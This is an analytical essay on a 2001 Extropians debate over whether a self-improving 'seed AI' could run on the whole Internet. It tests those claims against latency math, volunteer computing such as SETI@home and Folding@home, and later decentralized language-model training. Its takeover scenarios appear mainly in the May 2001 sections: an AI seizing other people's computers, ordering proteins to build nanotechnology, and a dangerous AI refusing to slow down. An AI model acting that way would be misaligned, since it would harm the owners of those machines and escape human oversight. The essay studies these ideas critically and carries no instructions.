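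Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. He expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 did so in 2013. His forecast for a $1,000 computer was further off. The RTX 5090, the graphics card that roughly met Moravec's forecast, reaches a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure at standard precision and about a twelfth at its lowest precision. The second comparison is fairer to him, since he assumed imprecise arithmetic of the kind neural networks use. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Growth had slowed, as Lanier had warned that trends do.

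Brain scanning is much further behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Nobody has made one of a human brain, which has about 86 billion. Such diagrams have contributed very little to the AI systems of the 2020s.

Language models such as GPT-3 owe much to the self-organizing methods that Kurzweil treated as a supplement. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight neural networks of nearly identical design on the same amount of text, changing mainly their size. The second largest could add two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. GPT-3, the largest, was thirteen times bigger and almost always added them correctly, though nobody had written an addition routine for it. The improvement came from using more hardware on essentially the same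 program, a result Lanier had given readers little reason to expect.

His argument about layers also fared badly. Nearly all large AI models run on Linux, and they became capable without rewriting it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model, and this quickly changing part of the system proved able to change a great deal.

But extra hardware helps less than these results might suggest. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as much computing reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11 percent. This is closer to the rule Vinge imagined, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, than to Kurzweil's curve. Developers compensated largely by buying far more chips, and Kurzweil's model did include growing spending.

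### How quickly software has improved

Researchers can now measure part of what Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed about by comparing how much computing newer and older methods need to reach the same result. If a newer method needs half as much, the software has become twice as efficient.

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues checked this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by testing the main innovations separately. The innovations they could identify accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over the whole period on small models, but nearly 7,000-fold on large ones. Most of the difference came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the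 design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing.

Other estimates from 2025 concern existing models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the cost of running models that efficiency tripled every year. Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the computing needed to match an earlier model's abilities may be falling much faster. Part of that gain probably comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which doesn't help anyone build the first model with those abilities.

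| Estimate | What is improving | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Output per programmer | 6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Training efficiency | More than 20 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Training efficiency | About 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training efficiency | About 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | Efficiency in use | About 8 months |
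| Scher | Computing to match an earlier model | About 2 months |

Kurzweil's figure measures something different from the others, since a programmer can become more productive while writing slower programs. The modern estimates also cover only neural networks, and Lanier's complaints about office software may still be fair. But in the field that mattered most to their argument, software has improved faster than computing per dollar by even the slowest of these estimates, which is the reverse of what both men assumed.

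The transformer was the kind of unforeseen advance that Lanier said would be necessary, but most of its benefit appears only in large models, which need large machines. A program confined to a small computer could have discovered the same design and gained much less from it. This complicates the question of whether an AI could improve itself on the hardware it already had.

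## The May 2001 argument over an AI running on the Internet

In late May 2001, the Extropians spent several days arguing over whether a seed AI could use the whole Internet as its computer. Yudkowsky set off the argument on 24 May by telling the list that a "significant faction" found the idea of a slow Singularity "silly". He expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day he did. In response, Spike Jones asked about weak hardware, and Yudkowsky replied on 25 May that the Internet had enough computing power "for transhumanity".

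In a scenario that Yudkowsky considered only slightly optimistic, the new AI would work out protein folding, order custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories, and have nanotechnology in three or four days.

He added that even if he was wrong about the computing power, the result would not be a slow takeoff, because a seed AI without enough of it would merely "hum around" and have no significant effect on society. List members mostly attacked his claim about the Internet and paid less attention to this second argument, although it is weaker.

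### How many brains the Internet could hold

Robert Bradbury replied on 27 May with an estimate. He assumed that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations per second and that the Internet consisted of about 10¹⁰ machines, each performing 10⁹. Together the machines would perform 10¹⁹, as many as a thousand brains, so an AI would need at least one machine in every thousand to match a single person. Bradbury doubted that it could get even that many, although the posters generally assumed that an AI could gain the use of other people's computers.

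Bradbury's figure of ten billion computers was far too high, at more than one for every person alive. The Internet Software Consortium (ISC) counted 109.6 million Internet hosts in January 2001 and 125.9 million in July in its twice-yearly survey. ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* defines a host as an Internet address that has a name, so the count could include addresses with no computer. The survey also missed machines without a named address of their own, including many office computers. But even if it missed four computers out of five, the true number would have been about 630 million, a sixteenth of Bradbury's.

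If each of the 125.9 million Internet hosts of July 2001 performed 10⁹ operations per second, they performed a total of about 1.26 × 10¹⁷ per second. How many human brains that equals depends on which estimate of the brain's processing speed one uses.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Brains the Internet could match |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 1,260 |
| Bradbury | 10¹⁶ | 13 |
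| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 |
| Bostrom's upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 1.3 |

Bradbury's case is much stronger with a realistic count of machines, because on his estimate of the brain's computing power, an AI would need one in every 13 computers online. Even these totals overstate the available computing power, since they assume 10⁹ operations per second per machine, the speed of a good new desktop, and most machines online were older. SETI@home, which ran on volunteers' computers, had assembled about a thousandth of a brain's computing power by Bradbury's estimate.

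Bradbury then supposed that the AI did get as much computing power as a human brain. He argued that it still could not improve quickly, because humans already have that much power and don't know how to redesign themselves. An AI that didn't understand itself would have to make copies, change them and discard the failures, but a machine with room for only one mind would have no room for the copies. Testing a hundred variants for a day each on the whole machine would take more than three months, during which the original could do nothing else. By Moravec's estimate, the Internet had enough computing power to test all hundred on the same day.

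This objection works well against blind trial and error, but less well against the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which was supposed to understand its own code. Like a programmer, such an AI could test a change to one component without copying the rest of itself. Whether anyone could write such a program was an open question.

Bradbury also thought the plan for nanotechnology required an AI already clever enough to make millions of dollars without being detected. He doubted that anything in 2001 was close to that, so he expected any existing AIs to improve very slowly and "save their pennies".

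### Rogers on slow connections

Later that day, in *AI over the Internet*, James Rogers (2001), who also posted as J. Andrew Rogers, raised a more basic problem. He was baffled that so many knowledgeable people had added up the Internet's processors as if they formed one computer. He argued that for most problems, spreading the work over slow connections would slow it down, and he thought this applied to "essentially *every* plausible AI architecture". He suspected the misconception was so common because few programmers had experience with distributed computing. He added that if the idea worked, chip design would have developed differently over the previous decade or two.

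He also thought some problems, such as protein folding, were arguably intractable even with every computer on the Internet. He was too pessimistic about protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learned from known examples, predicted the shapes of most proteins well using only one company's machines. But no general-purpose nanotechnology followed within four years.

Yudkowsky answered that a mature seed AI could adapt to any hardware, even "a galactic abacus". Rogers said this missed the point, because an AI's ability to move to the Internet would not matter if moving made it less capable. Adding computers to a distributed system speeds it up until it reaches a peak, after which adding more slows it down. Rogers expected an AI on the Internet to peak "very early indeed". He pointed out that a seed AI could work this out and might therefore decide not to move.

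Rogers said that anyone could prove this with a pencil and paper, but he left the proof to his readers. The natural place to begin is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes, observed in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra processors can help. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *N* computers and the rest must run on one, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

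Suppose a job takes one computer 1,000 seconds, of which 950 are spent on work that can be shared. A hundred computers finish the shared part in 9.5 seconds, but the other 50 seconds remain, so the job takes 59.5 seconds and runs 16.8 times faster. A hundred million computers would still take just over 50 seconds, and no number of computers can make the job more than 20 times faster.

Under Amdahl's law, extra computers eventually stop helping, but they never slow the job down. Rogers's peak appears only when communication also takes time. Suppose one computer coordinates the job and has to exchange ten messages with each of the others, one at a time. If a message takes a tenth of a second over the Internet, every extra computer adds a second of communication. On a fast local network, where a message might take a ten-thousandth of a second, it adds a thousandth of a second.

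| Computers | Speedup with instant messages | Speedup on a local network | Speedup over the Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 0.1 |

In this invented case, the Internet version is fastest with about 31 computers. With 1,000 it takes longer than a single computer would, and with 10,000 it takes ten times as long. The local cluster is fastest with about 1,000 computers, when it is twice as fast as the Internet version at its best.

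But the position of the peak depends on the program. If the first computer sends its messages to two others, and each of those passes them on to two more, a message can reach all 1,000 computers in about ten steps. The time spent on messages falls from a thousand seconds to about ten, and the Internet version runs 16 times faster than one machine. Rogers was right that performance can peak and then fall, and that it does so early for many programs. But his proof would have had to cover every possible AI design, including those nobody had thought of.

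Rogers came closest to a general argument on 28 May, when he told the list to choose any two of "scalability, integrity, stability". He said that theorems supported this and that an AI needed both integrity and stability, which left scalability to give up. The computer scientist Eric Brewer had presented a similar conjecture in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of it in 2002. They showed that when connections fail, a networked database cannot guarantee both that it answers every request and that every answer is up to date. It is less obvious that a mind needs such a guarantee than that a bank does, since people think with memories that are out of date and contradict one another.

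Rogers also made a practical argument. Some kinds of software were conspicuously missing from distributed systems, even though customers would have paid well to run them faster, and he thought there was a reason for this. Their absence is good evidence about the programs people knew how to write in 2001.

Rogers thought a useful AI on a "basement cluster" was perfectly feasible, and that its owner could improve it by adding machines close by, so he was not arguing that AI had to wait for new hardware. But if he was right, an AI would have far less computing power available than the Internet's total. The 32-processor cluster that Charles Hixson remembered as the minimum for a seed AI had roughly a two-millionth of that total. To reach human level on it, an AI would need software far more efficient than Moravec thought possible.

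### Measuring the delay

Yudkowsky conceded that the Internet was "dumbfoundingly slow" for anything whose parts had to communicate as closely as those of the human brain. He expressed this with a quantity called S. The next day he attributed S, with a question mark, to Anders Sandberg.

He had remembered correctly. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied the physical limits on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. The Extropians had known of the paper since Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, announced its publication to the list. Sandberg defined S as:

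S = length / (speed × time)

Length is the size of the system, speed is how fast signals cross it, and time is the length of one processing step. Dividing length by speed gives the communication delay, so S is the number of processing steps that fit into that delay. Signals in the brain travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second, which takes a millisecond. A neuron's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so S is 1. Within a single microprocessor of 1999, S was between 0.001 and 0.01.

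For a one-gigahertz processor, a step lasts a billionth of a second. If a message between two such processors takes 100 milliseconds, then:

S = 0.1 / 0.000000001 = 100,000,000

This agrees with Yudkowsky's description of parts of the mind being out of touch for "millions, billions, or even trillions of ticks". Sandberg's own value of S for the Internet was only about 3, "slightly higher than the human mind". He seems to have assumed a length of a thousand kilometres, signals travelling at nearly the speed of light, and a step of one millisecond, as in the brain. With an actual delay of 100 milliseconds and the same step, S would be 100.

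The figures of 100 and 100 million differ because they describe different kinds of minds. A program that imitates a brain at human speed has to update its neurons only once every millisecond or so, and its processors can do a million operations between updates. A program whose processors need one another's results after every operation has to wait a hundred million ticks each time. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence within hours, which required a program to run faster than human speed for at least part of that time, but did not require its processors to exchange results after every operation.

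S can also be used to check Rogers's guess that a task taking a basement cluster a day might take "years" over the Internet. If a message takes a ten-thousandth of a second inside the cluster, the cluster's S is 100,000, a thousandth of the Internet's. A task that consisted entirely of waiting for messages would therefore take a thousand times longer over the Internet, so a one-day task would take a thousand days, or 2.7 years. Rogers's guess is about right for this worst case, in which the processors do almost nothing between messages.

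### Large slow thoughts and small fast ones

Yudkowsky answered that an AI on the Internet would adapt its thinking to the network by splitting off many independent pieces of work and collecting the results "a second, minute, or hour later". He admitted that it could not increase the size of its largest fast thought, but said it could have very large slow thoughts or a huge number of small fast ones.

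This helps because each computer spends a larger share of its time working. If it works for a second and then waits a tenth of a second for a message, it spends 91 percent of its time working. If it works for a minute between messages, it spends 99.8 percent. The same reasoning applies to the job that failed on 1,000 computers. Suppose each computer gets 950 seconds of work of its own, instead of a thousandth of the original 950. The enlarged job takes 2,000 seconds, half of it spent sending messages one after another over the same slow connections. A single computer would need 950,050 seconds, so the Internet version is now 475 times faster. John Gustafson had made this point against pessimistic readings of Amdahl's law in 1988, after he and his colleagues got speedups of about a thousand from 1,024 processors by giving them bigger problems.

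A bigger job is useful only if someone wants it done, though. A home computer performing 10⁹ operations per second has about the computing power that Moravec estimated for the retina. An AI on the Internet could have had a hundred million fast thoughts at once, each using about as much computation as one eye uses to detect edges and movement. Yudkowsky's scheme works if such thoughts can combine into an insight, but he did not argue that they could. He said only that the mathematics of the network "can say nothing at all" about the loss at the level of thought. Rogers replied that he wasn't sure what this meant, and that the inefficiency might keep a seed AI from ever reaching critical mass.

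Sandberg's paper gives Yudkowsky some support. The brain as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, but people can react faster because low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems intervene when necessary. Sandberg suggested that a larger mind might have more such layers, with very slow ones at the top. He calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed its thinking. Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 kilometres apart over the surface, so such a mind could in principle span the planet, but only its lower layers could run a thousand times faster than a person thinks. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg again described large systems as hierarchies whose parts are synchronised internally but communicate with one another more slowly, and he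 compared them to the Web.

Ben Goertzel had tried to work out which of an AI's tasks could run on the Internet. He and his colleagues had designed Webworld, a companion to their AI system Webmind, to use spare computers on the Internet, but they had built only a crude prototype. He was certain that some parts of a digital mind suit the Internet very well and that others "just plain don't".

| Kind of connection | Work Goertzel thought it suited |
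|---|---|
| Supercomputer or powerful cluster | Conversation, perception and action in real time, and some step-by-step logical reasoning |
| Internet computers with a fast, constant connection | Breeding populations of procedures and testing them against a central database |
| Computers on modems or often offline | Searching log files for better settings for the system |

In Goertzel's division, the remote work is searching and tuning, while everything that has to happen in order or in real time stays in one place. This remote work resembles trial and error, which Bradbury thought the Internet lacked room for. If Goertzel was right, an AI could test many variants of a small procedure remotely without fitting a copy of its whole mind on each machine. He was drawing on one architecture, so his division doesn't rule out others, but he was the only one in the exchange who reported having designed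 such a system.

Yudkowsky agreed with him. He thought Rogers was picturing an AI as a single algorithm, such as a large search tree or neural network, because that was what AI researchers had been building. A real AI, he argued, would be a system of many components. It could rewrite the components that ran badly on the Internet and keep at home any thought that inherently needed a low S. This was a considerable retreat from the claim that the Internet had enough power for transhumanity, since the part kept at home couldn't use that power. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are built around large neural networks, which are much closer to the single algorithm he thought Rogers was picturing.

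Robert Wasley asked why there had to be only one AI. He imagined many independent intelligent systems, each with its own role, dividing a problem among themselves. This would remove the need for fast connections between machines, since each AI would do its own thinking and send out only its conclusions, much as scientists do. But no AI in the group could be cleverer than its own hardware allowed, so the result would be a larger workforce of AIs.

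John Marlow said that the Internet and computers would both get faster, and asked what stopped anyone from linking basement clusters together already. But if the delay stays the same, a faster processor has a higher S. At five gigahertz, S is 500 million, five times its value at one gigahertz. Better networks carry more data at once, but they can do little about the delay caused by distance. Light in an optical fibre takes 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, and a reply takes another 50. Sandberg's paper quotes the network engineer David Clark's remark that "You can't bribe God", meaning that money can cure a shortage of bandwidth but can't make light travel faster.

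Marlow's other idea, linking clusters over the Internet, was better. A fast thought could then use up to a whole cluster instead of a single home computer, and only slow thoughts would have to cross the Internet. Rogers said nothing that rules this out, and AI developers have since linked distant data centres in much the same way.

### Finney's circle

Hal Finney thought both sides were claiming more than they knew. Finney wrote that only a small fraction of problems seemed able to exploit the Internet, as Rogers said, but that nobody knew whether someone could design a mind to run efficiently there, as Yudkowsky said. The AI techniques of the time might divide up badly, but they were also nowhere near human-level AI. (When Goertzel replied, he credited this passage to Yudkowsky by mistake, and the error is easy to repeat because the archived copy of Finney's message lacks his name.)

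Finney also thought Yudkowsky's plan was circular. The AI would need the Internet's resources to become superhuman, but it couldn't use them until it was superhuman enough to redesign itself for such an awkward machine. The only solution he could see was Yudkowsky's own suggestion that the AI would need to be superhuman only at software design. An "idiot savant super-coder" might manage the redesign.

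This answer has some plausibility, since programs have often surpassed people at one task while remaining useless at others. But redesigning a mind to run in a hundred million loosely connected pieces doesn't seem like a narrow task, because the designer has to know which thoughts can be delayed, and that requires some understanding of how the whole mind works.

Yudkowsky accepted that the circle might hold, in which case he wrote that there would be no Singularity until somebody could buy a big enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. With smooth progress, the AI would become good enough to take off with the Internet's help a month or two before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer. Another month or two later, it could take off on whatever machine its makers had developed it on. He thought the Internet was worth having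 because ten million people could die during a few months' delay at the current death rate, but he expected the Singularity to come either way.

This position is much more moderate than the one he began with. If he was right, the argument about latency was over a difference of a few months, and a fast takeoff needed no particular hardware. But a difference that small is hard to believe if the Internet had the power he had claimed for it. Its theoretical total of 1.26 × 10¹⁷ operations per second was about 26,000 times the measured speed of ASCI White, the top-ranked supercomputer. An AI that needed all that power could run on ASCI White two months later only if its software had become 26,000 times more efficient, which would mean doubling its efficiency almost 15 times, or once every four days.

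At the pace Ho and colleagues measured for language models between 2012 and 2023, 15 doublings of efficiency take about ten years. Even at Scher's estimate of one doubling every two months, they take two and a half years. Yudkowsky may have expected the last steps to take-off to come from new abilities instead of efficiency, in which case this comparison isn't possible. Otherwise, his timetable is most plausible if slow connections make most of the Internet useless, as Rogers believed, because the Internet then gives an AI only a small advantage over a supercomputer.

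The original picture persisted despite Finney's circle and the delay between machines. In January 2002, an essay on the SL4 list described an AI absorbing the Internet within hours. Sending 100 megabytes to a home computer over the standard 56-kilobit modem took four hours, so an AI that needed to fill each machine's memory could not have taken over the computers much faster than that. Acquiring them quickly also would not have shortened the time a message took to travel between them.

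### Whether a slow takeoff was impossible

On 28 May, Samantha Atkins returned to the remark that had started the argument, writing that the fast path assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'". She said that somebody had to build a true AI, turn it into a superintelligence, and make sure that it was wise and friendly, and that a miscalculation would be "completely catastrophic". She thought that gradual enhancement might be the only way for human beings to become something more without massive destruction, though she expected plenty of suffering on that path too.

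Yudkowsky replied that the only assumption behind the fast path was that an AI above a certain threshold "flashes off to superintelligence". He described the slow path as building a human-equivalent AI that then "basically hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years". He called this "screamingly anthropomorphic" because it treated human ability as a natural place for a machine to stop.

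Hardly anyone defended that version. A slow takeoff can also mean that AI keeps improving, but only as fast as better computers and ideas arrive. Yudkowsky's argument that the hardware would be either sufficient or irrelevant left out this possibility. He had described such a case himself in 1998, when he thought an AI with a tenth of a brain's power might match a human and then wait years for faster machines. Bradbury's single brain-equivalent, with no room for copies, is another. Rogers allowed for a "*VERY* slowly" growing AI on the Internet, although he expected one on better hardware to overtake it.

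The two outcomes are the only possibilities only if an AI too weak to improve itself quickly is also too weak to matter. Yudkowsky asserted this, and nobody in the exchange pressed him on it. It has not held for AI in general. The language models of the 2020s changed how many people write and program while still depending on human engineers and new chips to improve. They are not seed AIs in Yudkowsky's sense, so they don't refute him directly, but they show that an AI can have large effects without taking over.

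In her next message, Atkins granted that he might be right about what was possible, but she did not believe anyone could build such an AI and have it turn out both friendly and wise in the time he expected. She also thought many people, including extropians, were uncomfortable with the "SysOp", a superintelligence that would run the world somewhat as an operating system runs a computer.

Yudkowsky answered that the question had been whether a fast takeoff was possible, and that a deliberately slow one would do little to reduce the danger. He admitted it would be nice for the programmers to have longer to work with a near-human AI. But he argued that a dangerous AI would refuse to slow down, and that if all the friendly ones waited, somebody would eventually build one that didn't wait. He also expected politicians to procrastinate forever.

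Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, added that 150,000 people were dying every day, and asked whether sparing the survivors a shock justified ten more years of that. Ten years at that rate is about 550 million deaths, or about 9 percent of the 6.2 billion people alive in 2001. But he counted only the deaths from waiting, and Samantha Atkins was worried about a catastrophe. If one counts only the people then living, and assumes that a successful Singularity would have ended death, the delay would have been justified if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than nine percentage points. If Yudkowsky was right that the existing computers were enough, holding back new hardware could not have secured that delay.

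## What Internet-scale computing has done since, from SETI@home to model training

When Rogers and Yudkowsky argued in May 2001, two projects were already using volunteers' home computers for science. SETI@home was two years old. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, had started in October 2000, and Sandberg told the Extropians that December that he had installed it. Researchers have since also trained large neural networks over the Internet, which is much closer to what Rogers and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

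### SETI@home and the ratio of work to data

SETI@home cut its radio recordings into pieces, each covering 107 seconds of a narrow band of frequencies (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, *SETI@home*, 2025). A piece held about 350 kilobytes and took several hours to process, according to *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015). A 56-kilobit modem could download a piece in 50 seconds. If the computer then worked for five hours, it spent less than 0.3 percent of its time waiting for data.

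Anderson (2004), the project's leader, wrote in *Going public* that tasks suited to this kind of computing must divide into independent parts, each needing a lot of computing for the amount of data it uses. Otherwise, sending the data can cost more than doing the work in one place. Home connections limited even SETI@home to a band only 2.5 megahertz wide, though it searched that band very thoroughly.

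For such tasks, volunteers' computers could outperform the best supercomputer in the world.

| Project and date | Volunteers' computers (trillion operations per second) | Leading supercomputer (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| SETI@home, about 2001 | 15 | ASCI White, 12 |
| SETI@home, September 2004 | More than 60 | Earth Simulator, about 35 |
| SETI@home, June 2013 | 668 | Tianhe-2, 33,860 |
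| Folding@home, 2020 | 1,010,000 | Summit, about 200,000 |

The figure of 12 for ASCI White is its theoretical peak. According to Infoplease, the source of the first row, SETI@home had cost $500,000, a tiny fraction of ASCI White's price, though the volunteers had paid for their own computers and electricity. SETI@home eventually reached about a thousand trillion operations per second, but by then supercomputers were far ahead. Volunteer computing regained the lead with Folding@home because of the pandemic. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that Folding@home grew from about 30,000 devices to more than a million in under three months.

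In the 2004 figures, SETI@home had about a million machines, so each supplied on average some 60 million operations per second, a sixteenth of what Bradbury had assumed in 2001. If all 125.9 million Internet hosts of July 2001 had contributed at that rate, they would have supplied 7.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is equivalent to 76 brains by Moravec's estimate and less than one by Bradbury's.

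Volunteers' machines were also unreliable. Because some people returned false results, SETI@home sent out each piece of work more than once, which used up a good part of its theoretical capacity. An AI that took over other people's computers, as the Extropians had assumed one could, would also have had to check their results.

### How Folding@home divided an indivisible problem

SETI@home's work was easy to divide, so its success is weak evidence about AI. Protein folding looked much harder to divide. Each step of a simulation starts with the atoms where the previous step left them, so a thousand computers cannot each take a thousandth of the steps. Larson, Snow and colleagues (2009), in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home*, describe Folding@home's first year, when one processor could simulate about a nanosecond of a protein's motion per day. At that rate, simulating a protein that folds in ten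 microseconds would have taken 10,000 days, or 27 years. The usual ways of dividing such a simulation stopped helping beyond tens or hundreds of processors, even on fast networks.

The team got around this by running many short simulations in parallel. An unfolded protein spends nearly all its time jiggling about until a chance movement carries it over an energy barrier, after which it folds quickly. If folding takes an average time T, the fraction of proteins that fold within a much shorter time t is about t/T. With T at ten microseconds and t at ten nanoseconds, that is one in a thousand. So if 10,000 computers each simulate ten nanoseconds, the protein should fold in about ten of the simulations, and the computers don't need to communicate with each other. If a protein has several barriers to cross, the server restarts all the other simulations from the point where one gets over the first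 barrier.

For this protein, the method stops benefiting from extra machines at around 10,000. If crossing the barrier takes a nanosecond, no number of computers can make it happen sooner. This fits Rogers's claim that distributed systems stop scaling, but the limit comes far later than the "very early" peak he expected for AI.

To check the method, the team simulated a small protein fragment on a cluster of 100 processors. They predicted a folding time of 4.7 microseconds, plus or minus 2, and the time measured in the laboratory was 6 microseconds.

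Rogers had taken the absence of many kinds of software from distributed systems as a sign that such software could not work there. Folding@home weakens that argument, since molecular simulation was also absent until somebody found a new algorithm. But the algorithm works because proteins spend so much time in stable shapes between changes, and other problems may not have a similar feature.

### Why training a neural network needs fast links

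A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary training, many processors hold copies of the network and work on different examples. Each calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error. The processors then average these changes and apply the average, so their copies stay identical. None of them can begin the next step until this exchange is complete. If the network is too big for one processor, developers also split it across several, which have to pass intermediate results to one another within each step.

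Data centres are built for fast communication between machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical delays of a few microseconds and capacities of hundreds of gigabits per second. Between homes, delays are tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and links carry at most hundreds of megabits per second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. The model's original training took about 235,000 steps. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the data exchange at each step would take eight days, and the whole training 5,000 years. Rogers was right that a program moved unchanged from a cluster to the Internet can become useless.

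But the 2001 argument was mostly about delay, while the main obstacle here is bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. If each step needed one exchange of messages with a delay of a tenth of a second, the delays would add only six and a half hours over 235,000 steps. Large groups need several rounds of messages per step, which might stretch this to days. Engineers can work around limited bandwidth by sending less data.

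### Many steps between exchanges

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to train a network across several sites with much less communication. Each site trains a complete copy of the network on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends out the difference between its current parameters and those it started from. The sites average these differences, use the average to update a shared network, and start again from that network. The researchers found that a network trained this way across eight sites performed as well as one trained across eight sites that exchanged updates at every step, with 500 times less communication.

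A site can contain several computers. Zachary Charles and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), describe the ideal arrangement as a group of closely linked processors at each site, with slow links only between sites. John Marlow suggested linking "basement clusters" in much the same way in 2001.

Later methods also compress what the sites send. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, shows how much the two savings achieve together. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had each site take 30 steps in 20 minutes and then send only the largest changes, coarsely rounded, which reduced the data 146-fold. At 32 bits per parameter, a full set of changes is:

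72 billion × 32 = 2.3 trillion bits

The table shows how long a site would need to upload its changes for those 30 steps at 110 megabits per second.

| Method | Data sent | Upload time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange at every step | 69 trillion bits | 7.3 days | 0.2% |
| Full exchange every 30 steps | 2.3 trillion bits | 5.8 hours | 5% |
| Compressed exchange every 30 steps | 16 billion bits | 2.4 minutes | 89% |

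The two savings multiply to a factor of about 4,400, and neither would have been enough alone. Lidin and colleagues measured 70 seconds of communication per round, so the sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. Communication would have taken longer at their stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, so the links were probably faster than reported.

Training across many sites also wastes computing, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and learn less from the same work. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model. They would still do the work of about 1,700 sites without losses, so on this projection adding sites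 keeps helping. Nobody has tried training across anything close to 10,000 sites.

### The largest models trained over the Internet

| Model | Parameters | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites at once | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites at once, at least 70 in all | Computing 94.5% of the time |
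| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines in all | 63% of a data centre's output for the same computing power |

The percentages for the first two models do not account for any loss in learning, and the third percentage measures something different, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. The model answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional data centre. It did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2 on several tests of everyday reasoning. The result is respectable, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Each site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so home computers could not take part.

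Pluralis-8B is closer to what the Extropians imagined. Most of the machines that trained it had consumer graphics cards and ordinary Internet connections. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, and each machine stored one. A batch of text went through one machine at each stage and back again, with the data between stages compressed about a hundredfold. Machines left 607 times in 40 days, or about once every hour and a half, and the system rerouted the work to other machines.

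The run processed about 170,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Based on the reported efficiency, about 26 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place, few enough to fit in four standard servers, could have matched the whole network. Rogers had predicted that a well-designed basement cluster would beat an AI spread over the Internet "by any useful metric". He was nearly right for this model, although the network could use machines people already owned.

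Training over the Internet also still uses far less computing than the largest runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest examples took about a thousandth of the computing used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, then still in training, falls in the same range. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

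Internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest models, and at those rates it would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because the organisers would have to gather so many machines. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. (Epoch AI puts that peak at more than twice Zimmerman and colleagues' deliberately cautious figure.)

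The companies with the most computing power have little reason to use the public Internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from training runs that large companies spread over several of their own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a run of the second kind across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first. They would spread out mainly because one place could not supply enough electricity.

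### Training and thinking

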